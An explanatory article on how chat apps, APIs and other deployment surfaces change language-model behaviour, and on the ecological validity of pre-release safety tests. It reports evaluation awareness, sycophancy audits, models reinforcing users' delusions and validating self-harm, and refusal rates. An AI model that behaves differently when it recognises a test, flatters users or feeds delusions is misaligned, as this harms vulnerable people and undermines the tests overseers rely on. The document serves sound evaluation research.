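# How deployment surfaces change AI behaviour and use, and what this means for pre-release safety tests

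## Deployment surfaces, pre-release tests and ecological validity

Large language models are AI systems that answer text with text, and most people know them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test each new model for safety before they release it. In much of this testing, a program sends typed messages straight to the model. The public instead uses the model through a chat app, a voice interface, a contact in a messaging app, or an account that replies to posts in a social feed. Decisions to release a model rest partly on how well the test results predict behaviour and harm in those places.

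The same message can reach a model under very different conditions in a pre-release test and in a deployed product. One example is "I haven't slept in four days and I can't see the point of any of it." In a test, a script sends that line to the model, stores the reply and forwards it to a grader. Nobody wrote the line in distress, and nobody will act on the reply. In a deployed product, a man might say the same words to his phone at two in the morning. Software may turn his speech into text and lose the shake in his voice. The product adds its own instructions before his words, and perhaps some notes from a conversation he had last week. He hears the reply as a voice and may do what it suggests.

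### Models, products and surfaces

A model is the trained network that takes in a message and produces a reply. A product is that model plus everything a company has built around it. A deployment surface is the place and form in which people use the model. A single product can have several surfaces, such as an app that offers typed chat and spoken conversation on separate screens.

Several products can also run on one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share a model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Developers can also add surfaces after the main round of tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of the new model, on September 3. On September 29 it added an appendix about "dots", always-on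 agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) that run on the same model.

Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Outside developers use the API to build the model into their own software. Most testers use it too, because a script can send thousands of prompts without anyone opening an app. A bare API call contains little besides the tester's message.

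A consumer product adds layers between the person and the model, including a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a few examples of these instructions from claude.ai, the company's chat site. One tells the model not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort. Another tells it to direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline, because an older one has closed.

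Another layer, routing, determines which model answers. When an automatic filter stops a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose reply the user then sees. Memory carries facts over from past conversations. Search brings in web pages, filters block or replace replies, and the display turns the remaining output into formatted text, speech or a public post. OpenAI also has a layer called safety context, which pools warning signs across conversations.

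Outsiders see little of the layers between a chat interface and the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through APIs and chat interfaces. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat interfaces, but the researchers could not attribute the gap to any one layer.

### What testers do before a release

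A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model's behaviour that a developer uses to judge whether the model is safe to release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers across the industry use a mix of synthetic prompts, prompts written by people, and messages from real use, all chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI says these tests are meant both to stress the model in situations that will almost never come up and to show how it misbehaves in general, and how often it will do so after release.

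The Fable 5.1 card describes the procedure in some detail and is recent enough to illustrate current practice at one large developer, although Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Its simplest tests consist of one message and one reply. Anthropic's set of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the score is the share of replies that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the bare API. A companion set of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects measures how often the model wrongly refuses, and Fable 5.1 refused none of them.

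In longer tests, an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, plays the user, who may be a person in distress. It follows a specification in which Anthropic's policy experts describe the user's persona, aims and tactics. The company scores each conversation against a rubric for the relevant risk area, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Policy experts also read transcripts and describe what they find. In the test of political even-handedness, a Claude model does the scoring.

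Whether a test uses a single message or a long conversation matters a great deal. Through the bare API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single messages that hinted at a risk of suicide or self-harm. In simulated conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%. The two tests score different things, so the gap does not isolate the effect of conversation length, but a reader who saw only the 99.30% figure would have badly misjudged the model.

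Anthropic runs most of these tests in two settings: on the bare API, and on claude.ai with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The model scored 60% on self-harm conversations on the API and 94% on claude.ai. Its child-safety score rose from 84% to 100%, while its election-integrity score fell from 90% to 88%, a change well inside the margin of error. The model is identical in both settings, so the gain on self-harm came mostly from the page of instructions in the system prompt.

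The API score for self-harm would have made claude.ai seem far more dangerous than the second test suggests, whereas the usual suspicion is that laboratory tests make a model look safer than it is. But the API is also a deployment surface, or at least something developers use to build one. A small company that builds a companion app on it with a careless system prompt may get a result closer to the 60%. Anthropic evidently recognises this risk, since it urges developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress.

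Even the claude.ai setting reproduces only part of the real site. Anthropic left out the safeguards it uses in production, such as automatic probes that monitor conversations live. It also changed the system prompt shortly before launch, after reviewers noticed that the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic reports that the change partly helped.

Besides the API and claude.ai, the Fable 5.1 card covers tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and of Claude using a browser or computer desktop. The Claude Code test has 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, and testers ran each ten times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports tests of coding and computer use without the extra production safeguards. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents has no heading for spoken conversation, messaging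 contacts or replies in a public feed, so none of its headings covers the situation of the man with his phone at two in the morning. Claude produces only text, so a spoken Claude needs a further layer to produce the speech.

OpenAI instead takes its main prompts from its Production Benchmarks, which are conversations modelled on hard cases from real use, particularly cases where earlier models had not yet given ideal answers. The company runs them on the model without system-level safeguards and scores the share of replies and actions that its policies do not forbid. It did include parts of the product in some tests, running its self-harm and violence conversations both with and without safety context, and its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A set made of a model's past failures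 shows whether the model has improved on them, but it does not measure how often users will run into them.

OpenAI lists three weaknesses in ordinary evaluations. Testers can only look for harms they have thought of. Their choice of prompts favours contexts where problems have already occurred. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how they behave. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled traditional test sets as tests almost every time and real traffic as tests 5.4% of the time. To address these problems, the company has begun using deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model rewrites the next reply in recorded real conversations.

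### Ecological validity

Pre-release tests may lack what psychologists call ecological validity, which here means the degree to which a test result predicts how an AI system behaves in the setting where people use it. In psychology, the term refers to how well a result predicts behaviour in a patient's daily life. For example, a patient who does well on a memory test at a clinician's desk may still forget to take pills at home.

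Wang and colleagues borrow three categories from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler (2001): content, task and context. For a language model, content is the input, including its wording, length and typing errors, and how much the person reveals. The task is what the model has to do with that input, such as choosing one of four answers, writing a single reply or carrying on a conversation for an hour. The context is the technical and social setting of the exchange, including any layers the product adds.

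The test script at the beginning matches real use in content, word for word, though a real person might ramble for a minute before reaching that sentence. It only partly matches the task, because the script stops after one reply and the man might not. It doesn't match the context. Other tests fall short on different dimensions. The content of OpenAI's Production Benchmarks resembles real conversations, at least difficult ones, but the company mostly runs the benchmarks on a model without its product. Wang and colleagues tested real chat interfaces, but used standard benchmark questions, which few people type into a chatbot of their own accord. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither covers all three dimensions.

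Construct validity is the separate question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, in any setting. For example, a tester might try to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, by counting how often the model writes "great question". That count would be as poor a measure in the finished phone app, with every prompt coming from a real user, as it is in the laboratory.

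A case from the Fable 5.1 card shows how hard it can be to judge whether a reply is harmful. Asked for the dose of an illegal drug to inject, the model declined to give one and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counts many such replies as failures because of their procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. Someone who works at a needle exchange might well score the same reply as a success. More realistic prompts would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what "harmful" means.

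For deployment surfaces, the failure that matters is the opposite one, where a test gives precise results that may not hold in other settings. A set of typed messages about injuries, with replies carefully graded by doctors, can measure very precisely whether a model recommends medical care when people type to it. It doesn't show whether the model does so when people mention an injury aloud and in passing, halfway through a chat about something else.

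### The argument in premises

The case against laboratory tests usually arrives as one claim, that they do not predict harm in use. It is really an argument with several premises, and they need different evidence:

1. Safety tests mostly sample one setting, typed prompts to a model with little or nothing around it.
2. The same model gives different replies to the same input on other surfaces (a response difference).
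3. People send different inputs on other surfaces from those that testers send (an input difference).
4. The same reply leads to different outcomes, depending on who receives it and where (a consequence difference).
5. These differences are so large, or so hard to predict, that test results cannot forecast harm.

The two system cards support the claim about sampling, although both companies now test some product layers. Anthropic's paired scores show that replies can differ a lot between two settings. People may type and say different things because a surface encourages self-disclosure (sharing personal information) or because they attribute human traits or feelings to the system (anthropomorphism). This is plausible but needs data on what people actually send.

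There is some direct evidence that outcomes depend on the person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without a profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With profiles, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

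For example, "rest and see how it feels tomorrow" is fair advice for most adults after a light bump on the head, but bad advice for someone who takes blood thinners. Still, the judge in this study was a language model, and the researchers did not check its ratings against human experts on any scale. Its scores are estimates of risk rather than records of harm to people who followed the advice.

### A formula for expected harm

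The premises about inputs, replies and consequences fit into one expression. Let s stand for a surface, x for an input and y for a reply. The expected harm per conversation on surface s is then

H_s = Σ_x p_s(x) Σ_y q_s(y|x) h_s(x,y)

Here p_s(x) is how often people on that surface send input x, q_s(y|x) is the chance that the system replies y to x, and h_s(x,y) is the average harm that follows when a person who sent x receives y. The sum runs over every reply to every input, so a rare input can add a lot to it if the harm is severe enough. Each factor has the subscript s because its value on the surface can differ from its value in the laboratory.

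Most safety scores estimate only q, for inputs that the testers chose. They do not include p, which is why OpenAI warns readers not to treat its error rates as frequencies. They include h only roughly, in that a grader has decided which replies look dangerous. A failure rate of 40% on simulated self-harm conversations therefore cannot be converted into a number of people harmed without p and h.

An example with invented numbers shows how errors in the three factors combine. A developer expects users to report an injury in one conversation in a thousand. In its tests, the model fails to advise seeing a doctor in 2% of these cases, and the developer assumes that one omission in ten leads to harm. On a voice surface, users mention injuries three times as often as expected, the model omits the advice far more often than in the tests, and users are more likely to take the answer as final.

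| Per million conversations (invented figures) | Laboratory estimate | On the surface | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that report an injury | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 (0.3%) | 3 |
| Replies to these that omit medical advice | 20 (2%) | 510 (17%) | 8.5 |
| Omissions that lead to harm | 2 (10%) | 102 (20%) | 2 |

The developer forecast 2 harms, but 102 occurred. The forecast was too low by a factor of 51, the product of three errors (3 × 8.5 × 2), of which only the 8.5 is very large on its own. If the testers had corrected that error by running their prompts on the finished voice product, where they would have measured an omission rate of 17%, but kept their other two assumptions, they would have predicted 17 harms, a sixth of the actual number.

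Errors in the rates can also cancel out. On a surface where injuries come up four times as often as in the laboratory estimate, a good system prompt might cut the omission rate from 2% to 0.5%. A million conversations would then contain 4,000 injuries, 20 omissions and, if one omission in ten leads to harm, 2 harms. The forecast of 2 harms is right, although two of the three rates behind it were wrong. Showing that inputs or replies differ on a surface therefore does not prove that the test misjudged the harm.

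The formula works best for a single exchange. In a long conversation, the model's last reply shapes what the person says next, so the inputs depend on the replies and the two factors are harder to separate. One can treat a whole conversation as a single x and y, but then any test will cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. H_s is also a per-conversation figure, so a surface with a very low H_s and a hundred million users may do more damage than one with a high H_s and a thousand users.

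### Which premise carries the weight

Pre-release tests could still be useful if inputs, replies and consequences all differed from those in the laboratory, provided the differences were stable. If a voice surface reliably produced 51 times the harm that the laboratory estimated, testers could multiply the estimate by 51. They could also still compare models, because a constant multiplier leaves their order unchanged, and a decision to release often depends on whether the new model is at least as safe as the old one. The tests would be much less useful if the multiplier varied between models or system prompts. The last premise in the list therefore needs the most evidence, but people assume it more often than the others.

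The Fable 5.1 card offers a little evidence on this. In it, Anthropic reports four models' scores on self-harm conversations in both settings, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Score on claude.ai | Score on the bare API | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14) | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7) | 60% (± 14) | 34 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6) | 63% (± 10) | 27 |
| Opus 5 | 90% (± 9) | 69% (± 9) | 21 |

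All four models did better on claude.ai than on the API, by more than the margins of error, so to that extent the API results transfer predictably. But the ranking changed: Fable 5 went from last on the API to first on claude.ai, while Opus 5 went from first to a tie for last. The margins are wide enough that this change may be due to chance, and four models tested on one subject provide limited evidence. Still, a developer who used the API results to choose the safest of the four for its chat site would have picked Opus 5.

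## Comparing a model's answers through its API and through the chat product

Anthropic could compare the bare API with claude.ai because it runs both, so it knew which model each used and had the site's system prompt. Outside researchers have neither piece of information. They can only run a matched-prompt audit, in which they use the chat product as a customer would, send the same words to the API and compare the replies. Because the wording is identical, a lasting difference between the replies is a response difference. In the formula for expected harm, the audit tests for a change in q, the chance of each reply. It does not cover what people ask or what they do with the answer.

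Few researchers compare a model's answers through its API and its chat product. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs. Researchers favour APIs mainly because companies build chat sites for people typing by hand, limit how quickly they can send messages, and may forbid automation in their terms.

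### Running a matched-prompt audit

From March to May 2026, Wang and colleagues audited seven systems, each a single model offered to customers through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They first paired each system with the nearest model on the API. For example, they paired "GPT 5.3 Instant" in ChatGPT's menu with gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Companies do not generally reveal which exact version of a model answers a given message, so the researchers had to rely on documentation, release notes and the names on the screen.

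Next they removed anything that could make one customer's answers differ from another's. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and asked each question in a new chat. They also switched off web search and other tools. They could not switch off Gemini's search, so they began each Gemini prompt, on both surfaces, with a request not to use it. Their software typed the prompts into the page instead of pasting them, because one site turned long pasted passages into file attachments, and the model there would have received different input from its API counterpart.

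Because companies update models without notice, the software opened a session on every surface, waited until the question was ready in all of them, and then sent it everywhere within seconds. It asked each question five times on each surface. It then converted the replies to plain text and used the same program to grade those from the API and the chat product. One researcher checked 1,280 replies, mostly ones that the program had marked wrong or could not read, and agreed with its reading of 98.7% of them.

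Memory and search are part of the product for most people, so an audit that switches them off compares the API with a version of ChatGPT that probably few customers use. That version still has a hidden system prompt, some routing and filtering, and whatever settings the company has chosen. If its answers differ from the API's, the surface matters, but even if they match, they might differ for someone with a year of saved memories.

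### Telling a real difference from chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on the same surface. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 90% of the time, both through the API and in the app. Two API runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and so will an API run and an app run. An auditor who asked many such questions once on each surface would find different answers 18% of the time, even though the surface had no effect on the answers.

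The remedy is to measure how often each surface disagrees with itself. Let a be the chance of a "yes" through the API and b the chance in the app. Then

(disagreement between surfaces) − (average disagreement within a surface) = (a − b)²

Disagreement rates make real differences between surfaces look small, because the extra disagreement on a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference in the chance of a "yes". If that chance differs by 20 percentage points between the API and the chat product, their answers disagree only 4 percentage points more often than repeated runs on the same surface do, averaged across the two.

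In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and in ChatGPT without logging in. They asked each question three times in each setup, both with and without web search. About half the questions came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people from different social groups. The rest came from SafetyBench, a set of questions on safety topics.

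| Questions | Two API runs disagree | Two app runs disagree | API and app disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ, with search | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

Most of the disagreement in the last column is noise, but in every row it is higher than in the other two columns. On SafetyBench without search, it exceeds the average of the two surfaces by about 4 points. Most SafetyBench questions have two options, so the formula roughly applies. It implies that the chance of a given answer shifted by about 20 points on every question or by much more on a few.

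The averages hide how much the difference between the app and the API depends on search. Without search, the app was 2.6 points less accurate than the API on SafetyBench (85.9% against 88.5%) and 2.8 points less accurate on BBQ, though the BBQ gap could be due to chance. With search on, accuracy on SafetyBench fell to 80.6% through the API but only to 84.4% in the app, making the app more accurate. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product if only one of them had search on.

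Encarnación and colleagues also compared the rest of each reply beyond the chosen option. Without search, 39.1% of the API's replies on SafetyBench contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the app's. With search, the API and the app shared only about 4% of their cited web pages. A multiple-choice grader does not measure these differences, but a user who reads the reasons and follows the links gets a rather different answer.

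### Accuracy and sycophancy

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, including school science, arithmetic word problems, specialist facts, social bias and sycophancy. All seven scored lower in the chat product than through the API. The accuracy gap averaged 3.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking had the smallest gap, at 1.9 points, and GPT 5.4 Thinking had the largest, at 4.6. The gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was about as large as the typical difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were used through the API.

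Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons, one for each system on each benchmark, and 42 showed a gap larger than chance would explain. In a few of these, the chat product did better than the API. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 93.9% on BBQ in ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API. Encarnación and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found the app slightly worse, so the published audits disagree about which surface gives more biased answers. The two studies used different BBQ questions, and Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT logged out, while Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

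The differences are much larger for sycophancy. The test, part of a benchmark called ELEPHANT, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version told from the other person's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks, so the test can detect sycophancy without anyone having to decide who was right.

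Averaged over the seven systems, the models avoided siding with both parties in a quarrel in 79.1% of pairs through the API and 67.2% in the chat products. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 72.6% to 44.2%, so it sided with both parties in more than half the quarrels on claude.ai. Only GPT 5.3 Instant was less sycophantic in its app, by 3 points, and that difference may be due to chance.

Klem and Peters repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,000 such pairs and another 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. They collected 57,000 replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On the second set of posts, they checked whether a model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. The chat products were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times those of the API. DeepSeek, however, told both sides of a quarrel that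 they were right in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% in its app.

Two groups using separate software found the same main pattern, so it is fairly solid. The cause is less clear. Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm and supportive, and that this warmth turns into flattery. This is plausible, but they had no access to the instructions, and a warmth instruction would not explain DeepSeek's results. The test of paired quarrels also allowed the models to give only a verdict, without an explanation, which is not how people usually discuss family quarrels with a chatbot.

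### Imitating the product with a system prompt

If the hidden system prompt causes the gap, testers can easily fix it by adding the prompt to their API calls. Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts. The average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The scores on the paired quarrels, where higher means less sycophantic, show why the average hardly changed.

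| System | API | API with circulated system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

With the added prompts, only GPT 5.4 Thinking came close to matching its chat product. Gemini's prompt changed its score by 30 points, which took it past the chat product's score. Claude Opus's prompt made the model less sycophantic, even though its chat product is more sycophantic than the API.

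System prompts can still matter. The circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, and in Anthropic's own tests a near-final version of the real prompt greatly improved Fable 5.1's self-harm score. Adding the circulated prompts made the API about as inconsistent from run to run as the chat products, but did not reproduce the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues also varied the API's randomness settings on two of the benchmarks, which made no detectable difference to accuracy. Changing how long a model reasons made little difference.

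A developer may not need the exact score if the API ranks models in the same order as the chat product. Wang and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on specialist facts, where the systems' scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where they all scored between about 92% and 96%. These figures are rough because there were only seven systems, but they fit the expectation that modest changes in scores mostly reorder models whose scores are close. On the paired quarrels the correlation was 0.50, and GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last of the seven through the API but third in the chat products.

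### Conversations that go wrong slowly

All the tests so far stop after one reply. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared whole conversations on subjects where a bad reply could do real damage. They took 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark, several of which suggest mania or belief in a conspiracy. In one, the user has slept for two hours and thinks the lifts in the building are stopping wherever the user imagines. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be trusting and to follow the chatbot into delusion if it led that way.

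Each opening started four conversations, one with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) in ChatGPT and one with each through the API, for 56 in all. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the ChatGPT conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (such as reinforcing a delusion) and four helpful ones (such as suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

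| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| All helpful behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

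GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Through the API, it reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly and almost never suggested outside help. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT, but this result is less reliable than GPT-4o's. With 14 conversations on each surface, GPT-5's gap in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error, and its larger gap in helpful behaviour is less than two standard errors.

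Harmful behaviour fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on both surfaces, by a factor of 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in ChatGPT. A company that measured its progress through the API would correctly conclude that GPT-5 is safer, but would overestimate the improvement for its ChatGPT users by about a factor of two.

The gap between GPT-4o's behaviour through the API and in ChatGPT was wide from the first turns but had closed by about the fifteenth, when the model was reinforcing delusions equally strongly in both. Assistants noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT would begin by recommending professional help and later start to play along. A short test of ChatGPT would have missed this change.

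One possible cause is routing. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI had announced it might pass sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model, and they saw no sign that the API does the same. If such routing happened here, some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o came from another model.

The grading is a weak point because the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and whoever pasted a message into ChatGPT knew which surface they were grading. However, GPT-5 also graded every reply, and the main results were the same.

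### Pseudo-science, refusals and filters

The widest gap in these audits was for Grok, the model xAI builds into the social network X. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a short statement from 0 to 100. The statement moves from accepted ideas about kinship and altruism to the claim that migration threatens the genetic integrity of populations, a step evolutionary biologists reject. As a check, the researchers also asked about a textbook account of natural selection and the old theory that parents pass on the muscles they build. Every model rated the first near 100 and the second near 0, through both the API and the chat product.

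In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the migration statement an average score of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. Thirteen of the 15 web runs returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42. In one run the model wrote 40 and then added a 0 after it. Two other versions of Grok on the same site, which reason before they answer, averaged 19 and 34 and never gave a 0, so Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a malfunction. Zero is still close to the right answer. Someone who tested only the API that month would have concluded that the website promoted ethnonationalist pseudo-science, when the model was mostly returning zeros there, apparently by accident.

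Other models had smaller gaps, which varied in direction. Gemini 3 Pro rated the statement 15 through the API and about 36 on the web. Three months earlier, GPT-4.1 had rated it about 35 through the API and 13 on the web. Claude Opus 4.1 returned 25 every time through the API but refused to give a number in all 15 of its web runs, on the grounds that a score would lend the claim credibility. GPT-5.1 Chat, by contrast, sometimes refused through the API.

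These findings all come from one statement and a prompt that demanded only a number. The researchers also set the API's randomness to zero, which they could not do on the web, so the wider scatter of the web ratings is weak evidence of a difference between the API and the chat product. The randomness setting could explain gaps of a few points, but not a gap of 70.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested refusals and filtering by sending 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025, both through the API and on the web. The statements ranged from a wish to kill the leader of one's country to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square. GPT-4o, used as the judge, classed 18% of replies from the web versions of both products as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from GPT-5's.

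The finding fits the common assumption that companies protect the public more carefully than they protect developers. But the researchers ran each statement only once on each surface, so they could not measure run-to-run variation. With 100 statements, the difference between 18 and 13 could easily be chance, and the difference between 18 and 9 is borderline. The judges also agreed poorly about what counts as moderation. A separate classifier found a difference in the same direction but at very different rates, 82% on the web and 58% through the API. Moderation may protect somebody in the first example, but it only withholds history in the second, so more of it is not always safer.

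### Endpoints that change under the same name

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results that SpiralBench had collected in mid-August using the same 14 opening messages. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-5 graded both sets of results, and GPT-4o's stable results suggest that the test itself had not changed.

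The endpoint (the address to which a program sends its request) had kept the name gpt-5-chat-latest throughout. OpenAI's documentation describes it as a pointer to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it is meant to change. This makes the endpoint a good choice for matching the current app but a poor one for getting results that still hold a month later. A safety score from such an endpoint therefore needs to be reported with the date of the test.

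Products also change over time, sometimes while the API stays the same. In late October 2025, Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4 on the web gave their migration statement ratings from 10 to 92. Two weeks later it rated the statement about 71 with almost no variation, while Grok 4 through the API rated it 25 throughout. Between the two tests, Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI documented no change. A new system prompt could explain the shift, but so could a switch to a different model. Grok 4 Fast rated the statement exactly 70 in every API run later that month, and outside testers could not tell if the website had started using it under the old name.

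Repeated measurement is the obvious answer, but a change of model can make the results hard to interpret. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a website that charts how often AI services flag Wikipedia material on social questions. The paper follows OpenAI's chat models with GPT-4.1 up to July 2025 and with GPT-5 from August, so a jump at that point could come from the new model or from a new policy.

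### Whether both sides run the same model

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the app run the same version of a model, which Wang and colleagues call a central limitation of their audit. If ChatGPT uses a smaller or differently trained version of the model offered under the same name through the API, then some of the gap between their answers comes from the models rather than the product layers.

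To explain why the answers differ, a researcher has to know whether the API and the app ran the same version of the model. A hospital that relies on a safety score from the API but gives its staff the app has a problem either way. A developer testing before a release knows exactly which version it is testing, so outside audits may exaggerate the error in its own tests. Even so, product layers alone can produce a large gap. The best evidence is Anthropic's paired tests, in which the model was held fixed and the self-harm score still changed by 34 points.

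Wang and colleagues ruled out some mundane explanations for the gap. On each of four systems, three accounts had BBQ scores that differed by no more than chance, so the gap does not seem to come from a few unusual accounts. Time of day explained almost nothing. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, which may have affected their results. Scarso and colleagues also started with OpenRouter but dropped it when ratings obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs.

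### What the gaps say about harm

Much of this evidence measures accuracy rather than safety. The largest drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on an ordinary benchmark was GPT 5.4 Thinking's fall from 94% to 75% on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two words fits a blank. The drop is startling, but mistakes on these puzzles are harmless. Seven of the nine benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, so the headline figure of 3.4 points should not be used to estimate how much more dangerous the app is. The sycophancy scores are more relevant to safety, and the delusion conversations are more relevant still, but a language model played the user in those conversations, and there were only 14 per condition. The audits also used only typed text, so they don't cover spoken conversation.

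API tests can overstate danger as well as understate it. GPT-4o looked more dangerous to a deluded user through the API than in ChatGPT, and DeepSeek looked far more sycophantic than in its app, but most other models looked less sycophantic through the API than in their apps. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave psychological questionnaires to the same seven models on both surfaces, reports lower hostility through the API, although the researchers had expected the chat interfaces to have stricter safety restrictions. A developer therefore cannot correct for the surface by adding a standard margin to every score.

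Understating a model's danger is the more serious error, because the model then reaches the public and the developer will usually learn of the mistake from users. A test that overstates the danger may hold back a decent model or lead a company to add a filter it did not need. Anyone who has to decide from API results alone can put some trust in a large difference between two models, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but has much less reason to trust a narrow pass.

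## What people ask and disclose on different surfaces

Outside a matched-prompt audit, people write their own prompts, which determine p, how often each input comes up on a surface. A developer can measure the model's reply to every test prompt perfectly and still misjudge the harm if users send different prompts, or send the same ones more often than expected.

### Phones, desktops and the API

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared phone and desktop use in 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers randomly sampled about 144,000 conversations a day from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Software labelled each conversation with a topic and an intent, such as searching for information or getting advice, and no researcher read the conversations.

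On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour. On desktops, work and careers led from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and technology led the rest of the time. Religion and philosophy ranked higher in the early hours of the morning.

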